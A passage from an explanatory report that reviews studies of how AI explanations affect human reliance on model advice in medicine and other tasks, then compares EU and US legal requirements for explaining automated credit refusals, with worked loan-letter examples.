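| Reasoning summary | 79% (21%) | 52% (45%) | 57% (48%) |
| Argument for | 77% (33%) | 61% (37%) | 51% (54%) |
| Arguments for and against | 62% (29%) | 64% (36%) | 57% (46%) |

People who knew the answer did best without any explanation, while everyone else did worst without one. People who thought they might solve the problem did best when they saw both sides. Those who couldn't solve it did slightly better with the full reasoning trace than with both sides. These groups are even smaller, so the exact order means little.

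Readers were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the reasoning trace in only 57% of cases. When readers found a trace helpful, they accepted more answers (87%, compared with 36% when they found it unhelpful) but judged fewer correctly (56%, compared with 67%).

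### Trials with doctors

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with a language model's answer and passages from the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can measure reliance only in cases where the advice could change whether the answer is right. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were initially wrong switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were initially right keep their answer despite wrong advice. Both should be close to 100%, but here both were about 64%.

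The physicians had also judged whether the passages supported the model's answer.

| Physician's view of the passages | Wrong physicians who adopted right advice | Right physicians who resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A passage that seems to support a wrong answer may therefore be more dangerous than no support. Physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease but did not show that the answer was right. But in only 48 cases was the physician right before receiving wrong advice. The physicians also saw the model's answer before they judged the passages, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

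The clearest counterexample is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Gain in accuracy over working alone (points) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
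|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning for one diagnosis | 12.2 | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. Radiologists who read this reasoning followed over 90% of the model's correct diagnoses, and they followed wrong ones about as rarely as radiologists who got almost no explanation. So a long, fluent explanation of a single answer doesn't necessarily make specialists rely too much on the model.

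However, GPT-4 itself was right more often with step-by-step reasoning (80%) than with the list (65% for its first suggestion). It also made mistakes on different cases depending on the format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians, but biased answers removed much of the benefit, and adding the model's reasoning didn't restore it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

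### Why do readers accept mistakes?

One suspect is fluency. A long, assured text may sound as if its writer knows the subject. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. To measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, they used the area under the curve:

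$$AUC = \frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j]$$

Here *c_i* is a reader's confidence in a right prediction, *c_j* is their confidence in a wrong one, and *N₊* and *N₋* are the numbers of right and wrong predictions. The score is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the reader is more confident in the right prediction, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a loan officer is 90% and 70% confident in two right predictions, and 80% and 60% confident in two wrong ones. The officer is more confident in the right prediction in three of the four pairs, for a score of 0.75. If a longer text adds 5 points to every estimate, the officer trusts the model more but still scores 0.75.

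In the experiment, long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) made people more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), which in turn made them more confident than a single sentence about how sure the model was. But people scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, so the extra words did not help them recognise mistakes.

Fluency can't be the whole cause, because people also follow wrong advice that contains no fluent text. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received a suggested category for each mammogram. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which may have made the radiologists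 less cautious. None of the studies the review found directly tested whether fluent language makes people more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Readers may also not bother to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research showing that people overrely less when checking is more worthwhile to them. More time isn't enough, though. Kayser and colleagues' participants spent 43 seconds per X-ray with text and 36 without an explanation, and the text still misled them.

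Whether readers can check seems to matter more. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on visual puzzles and LSAT questions, with a model that was right 60% of the time. They counted how often people replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

| Task and support | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
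|---|---|---|
| LSAT, answer only | 63% | 28% |
| LSAT, answer and explanation by a language model | 89% | 48% |
| Visual puzzles, answer and explanation by a language model | 84% | 16% |

On the LSAT questions, explanations reduced overreliance and increased acceptance of right answers. People with explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, more than the model alone. On the puzzles, the explanation group corrected the fewest mistakes of the groups with support, though the differences between these groups were not quite significant. Readers can compare a logical argument with the text of a question more easily than they can check a verbal description of a pattern against a picture. In Bansal and colleagues' larger LSAT experiment, explanations did harm when the model was wrong. Each group here had only 20 people, so the contrast between the two LSAT results remains unresolved.

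A loan officer is in between, because the officer can check the applicant's debts in the bank's records but can't look up whether the applicant will repay.

### Giving both sides

If readers accept wrong predictions because the explanation supports only one answer, adding arguments for the other answer should help. The false-trust study provides weak support for this. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the words in a review that counted against the model's answer. This tended to reduce the harm when the model was wrong, but also reduced the benefit when it was right. They then showed both sides only when the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

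The source of the opposing argument matters. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the model answered a mathematics problem correctly, and the argument against it listed mistakes that somebody might make in the calculation but that the answer did not contain. Such an argument makes readers doubt right answers as much as wrong ones. For a loan, the explainer can supply real opposing evidence, such as features that lowered the predicted risk, and a program can include these features even if they rank below the top few.

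Listing several options is different from giving arguments for and against one. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis more often when it came first in a list of five than when it was presented in the other formats. The researchers suspect that a long list seems complete, so people stop looking for alternatives.

### Stating uncertainty in words

Steyvers and colleagues had the language model begin its explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident in the answers when the wording was more certain. The researchers then selected the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal probability for its answer. With these responses, readers' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

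The readers' own answers did not become more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, so realising that the model might be wrong helped them little. A loan officer who gets the same warning can ask for more documents or pass the case to a colleague. However, the wording must be based on a measured probability, because a language model that adds "possibly" for style would make the warning less informative.

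### Evidence that the reader can check

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a language model's answers. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both.

| What accompanied the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
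| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

The wrong answers were popular because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased readers' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

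Most of the 308 people (189) never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. The sources were also mostly accurate, unlike the misleading passages in Chanda and colleagues' study.

An explanation can reveal that an answer is wrong by contradicting itself. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the population of Brazil as 213 million and that of South America as 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Only three explanations had such contradictions, so this result is tentative. But a program that revises an explanation until it is coherent, like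 the critic that He and Martens tested, could remove contradictions that would have alerted readers to a mistake.

Putting the evidence on the same screen may work better than links. In *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let participants click to open the documents behind each prediction. Participants said these documents were the most useful information, whether the model was right or wrong. They consulted the documents less often when they also had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed flawed.

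Another option is to have people decide before they see the prediction. *Is That Clear?* summarises evidence that encouraging deliberation reduces overreliance, although people like it less. Deciding first does not always prevent overreliance, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did so and still abandoned 23 correct answers.

For the applicant with the 70% risk, the bank could first ask the officer for a provisional decision and then show this note beside the credit record:

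> The model predicts a 70% risk of default, mainly because our records show debts of £40,000. That figure is a year old. If the debts are now £19,000, the predicted risk falls just below our 40% limit. Please check the current figure before you decide.

The note gives the officer a specific fact to check and explains why it matters. To test whether it works, the bank could include some cases with outdated debts in a trial and count how many the officers catch with the note and without it.

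## What must an explanation say to be intelligible in law?

An applicant can catch an outdated debt figure that a loan officer missed, but only if the bank reveals the data it used. EU law gives people a right to an explanation when an automated system refuses them. American law requires lenders to give the main reasons for refusing credit, and a letter can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

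### A refused phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK a score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", yet this score suggested that her credit was very good. The agency refused to reveal more, claiming that the rest was a trade secret.

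An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she had. CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get her own data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year.

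The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU first considered the word "meaningful". The Dutch version of the GDPR uses a word for "useful" and the Romanian version a word for "relevant", while the English and German words can mean both understandable and valuable. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation that is easy to read but useless would not be enough.

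The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, easily accessible and in plain language, and people must be able to understand which of their data the system used. Its main purpose is to let them contest the decision, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

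Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank therefore couldn't satisfy the CJEU by sending the applicant its model's parameters or a table of 280 SHAP values. Even a printout of an interpretable model could fail if it was long. But the complexity of a model doesn't excuse a bank from explaining it.

The CJEU also suggested that, for credit profiles like CK's, a court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the CJEU did not use the term. It left the decision to the Austrian court, so lenders can't assume that any counterfactual will be enough.

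The judgment doesn't give applicants everything they would need to check an explanation themselves. If a lender believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it has to show that information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a law like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

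### Decisions with a human in the middle

The GDPR right applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". The law firm Arthur Cox notes that in an earlier case, SCHUFA, the CJEU treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore probably couldn't avoid the right by having an officer sign every refusal the model recommends.

When the officer really does decide, the EU's AI Act may give the person a right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal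 or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

The bank would have to tell the refused applicant that the officer saw a predicted risk of 70%, how much weight the officer gave it, and what else led to the refusal. A SHAP table can't show this because it describes only the model. The patient with the hypertension prediction would probably have no right under Article 86, since the Act generally treats diagnostic software as a medical device and not as a system listed in Annex III.

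It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists the original date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postpones obligations for high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed a flexible start, no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the European Parliament insisted on fixed dates instead.

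The Commission's updated text shows no change to Article 86. That article is in Chapter IX of the Act, whereas the main obligations for high-risk systems are in Chapter III. Read literally, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are also in Chapter III, so a bank could argue that the right to an explanation has no effect until those rules apply. Answering requests for explanations now would be safer for the bank.

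### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before machine learning became common in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

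The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any principal reason. The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

In other ways, the standard is undemanding. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. In the CFPB's example, "age of automobile", the applicant may not know whether the car was too old or too new. The rule puts accuracy ahead of plausibility, whereas the CJEU also requires the applicant to understand the explanation.

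The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. In an invented example, a bank gives points for debt and income, and more points are better:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants at or just above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 30 | 16 |
| Income | 12 | 22 | 24 |

One method ranks factors by how far the applicant falls below all applicants. The gap is 20 points for debt and 10 for income, so debt comes first. The other method measures the gap from people who barely passed. It is then 6 points for debt and 12 for income, so income comes first. The bank can list both factors here, but if it had twenty factors and room for four, the two methods could produce quite different letters, and both would be lawful.

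When a model only adds up points for each factor, the comparison with all applicants gives the same ranking as SHAP, because each SHAP value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average. An opaque model usually has no separate points for each factor. The commentary also accepts other methods whose results are "substantially similar", but it's unclear how a bank would show this for a model in which income matters more when debt is high.

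### Is the guidance on complex models still in force?

The CFPB circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that a lender can't defend itself by saying its technology is too opaque to understand, and may not use a complex model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. This comes close to Rudin's position, but it would still allow an opaque model whose explanations the lender can verify.

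The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular about the misuse of checklists (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The agency's notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" but rules out enforcing or relying on the guidance.

Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the CFPB issued a new circular on complex models in May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools, and his summary closely resembles the 2022 circular. A bank should confirm with the CFPB that the new circular exists before relying on it.

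The duty to give accurate reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on any of these circulars. The CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three changes, which concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs. None of them affects the statement of reasons.

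Some states are adding requirements. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that also cover those two activities. If a model had used both an applicant's debts and their income, a letter that gave only the debts would no longer be enough there.

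### A list, a counterfactual and a narrative

The applicant with the 70% risk could get any of three explanations:

| Explanation | EU standard (GDPR) | US standard (Regulation B) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list: "1. Amount of debts. 2. Income." | Probably too little, since it doesn't show how these data led to the refusal | Enough, if these were the principal reasons |
| Counterfactual: "With debts of £19,000, you would have got the loan." | Possibly enough, but safer if the bank also names income | Risky, because it leaves out income |
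| Narrative: "High debts are the main reason, since large repayments leave little room for unexpected bills. Your low income also raised the risk." | Possibly enough, if it also makes clear how the system reached the refusal | Enough, because it names both reasons |

Income may or may not be a principal reason here. It accounts for 15 of the 50 points that SHAP explains, but an average income alone wouldn't have changed the decision. Regulation B sets no numerical threshold, so a cautious bank would include income.

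A counterfactual can also leave out the main reason. Suppose another applicant has a risk of 41%, just above the limit. High debts raised the risk by 20 points, but one more year in the same job would have lowered it to 39%. A search for the smallest change might select the extra year. "With one more year in your job, you would have got the loan" is true and useful, but it mentions a minor factor and leaves out the debts.

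The narrative's remark about unexpected bills is an assumption that neither standard requires. American lenders don't have to explain why debt matters, and European applicants have a right to know the principles the system applied, not to hear a plausible story about them. The remark would be harmful if it led applicants to think the model had examined their savings or monthly budget.

It isn't difficult to combine the useful parts. Leaving aside the standard American notices about discrimination and credit reports, this letter would probably meet both standards:

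> We refused your loan automatically. A computer model estimates the risk of default from an applicant's income and debts. Your estimated risk was 70%, and we refuse every application above 40%. The main reasons were your debts of £40,000 and your income of £18,000. With debts of £19,000 and no other changes, you would have got the loan. An average income with the same debts would not have been enough. You can tell us if either figure is wrong, and you can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

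The last sentence reflects the GDPR, which gives people a right to human intervention in most such cases. Neither standard requires the bank to test whether applicants understand the letter, so a legally adequate letter can still leave many of them with false beliefs.

### Clear reasons that were not the real ones

"Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it didn't explain why the operator turned CK down. The CJEU held that if the real assessment differed from the one the agency described to her, the agency must explain how it reached the real result. Rewriting the original explanation in simpler words would not meet that requirement.

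A fluent narrative can fail in the same way. The text that Pratama and Tseng audited attributed the risk to factors that had lowered it, including the applicant's age, and left out the size of the loan, which mattered most. An American lender that sent this text would give false reasons and omit a principal one. It would also risk a discrimination complaint, since ECOA restricts the use of age. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to say whether a factor raised or lowered the risk, so a plain list of factors would avoid errors about direction.

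Ready-made wording carries a similar risk. The sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* include a box for "Excessive obligations in relation to income". If the bank's model scores total debt and income separately, this box doesn't quite match. A lender doesn't comply by ticking the closest reason when it isn't the one actually used, so the bank should write "amount of existing debts" under "other". A language model that rephrases factors to sound familiar could easily make the same mistake.

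Reasons from the wrong stage of the process are also inaccurate. Suppose the bank automatically refuses applicants above 45% and an officer decides cases between 35% and 45%. If the officer refuses someone in this middle group after looking at their employment history, the CFPB requires reasons from both the model and the officer. If a fixed rule refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the letter must mention the bankruptcy. An explainer run on the model would miss the officer's reasons and the fixed rule, so a narrative that matched the explainer's output perfectly could still break the law.

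The loan grade that hides past defaults is a harder case. Giving "your loan grade" as the reason is accurate, because the model did use the grade. But the grade is the lender's own summary of the applicant, so this reason is hardly more specific than saying their score was too low. In a similar situation, when a lender refuses someone because of missed payments on a credit report, the CFPB requires the lender to mention the missed payments, not just the report. The bank should therefore find out what lowered the grade and include the old default in its explanation.

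A bank that relies on an explainer also needs evidence that the reasons in its letter actually led to the refusal. If the letter cites the applicant's debts, the bank can rerun the model with average debts and check whether the decision changes. It should keep the result with the applicant's data and the model version, because a European court or data protection authority may ask for information that the applicant could not see.
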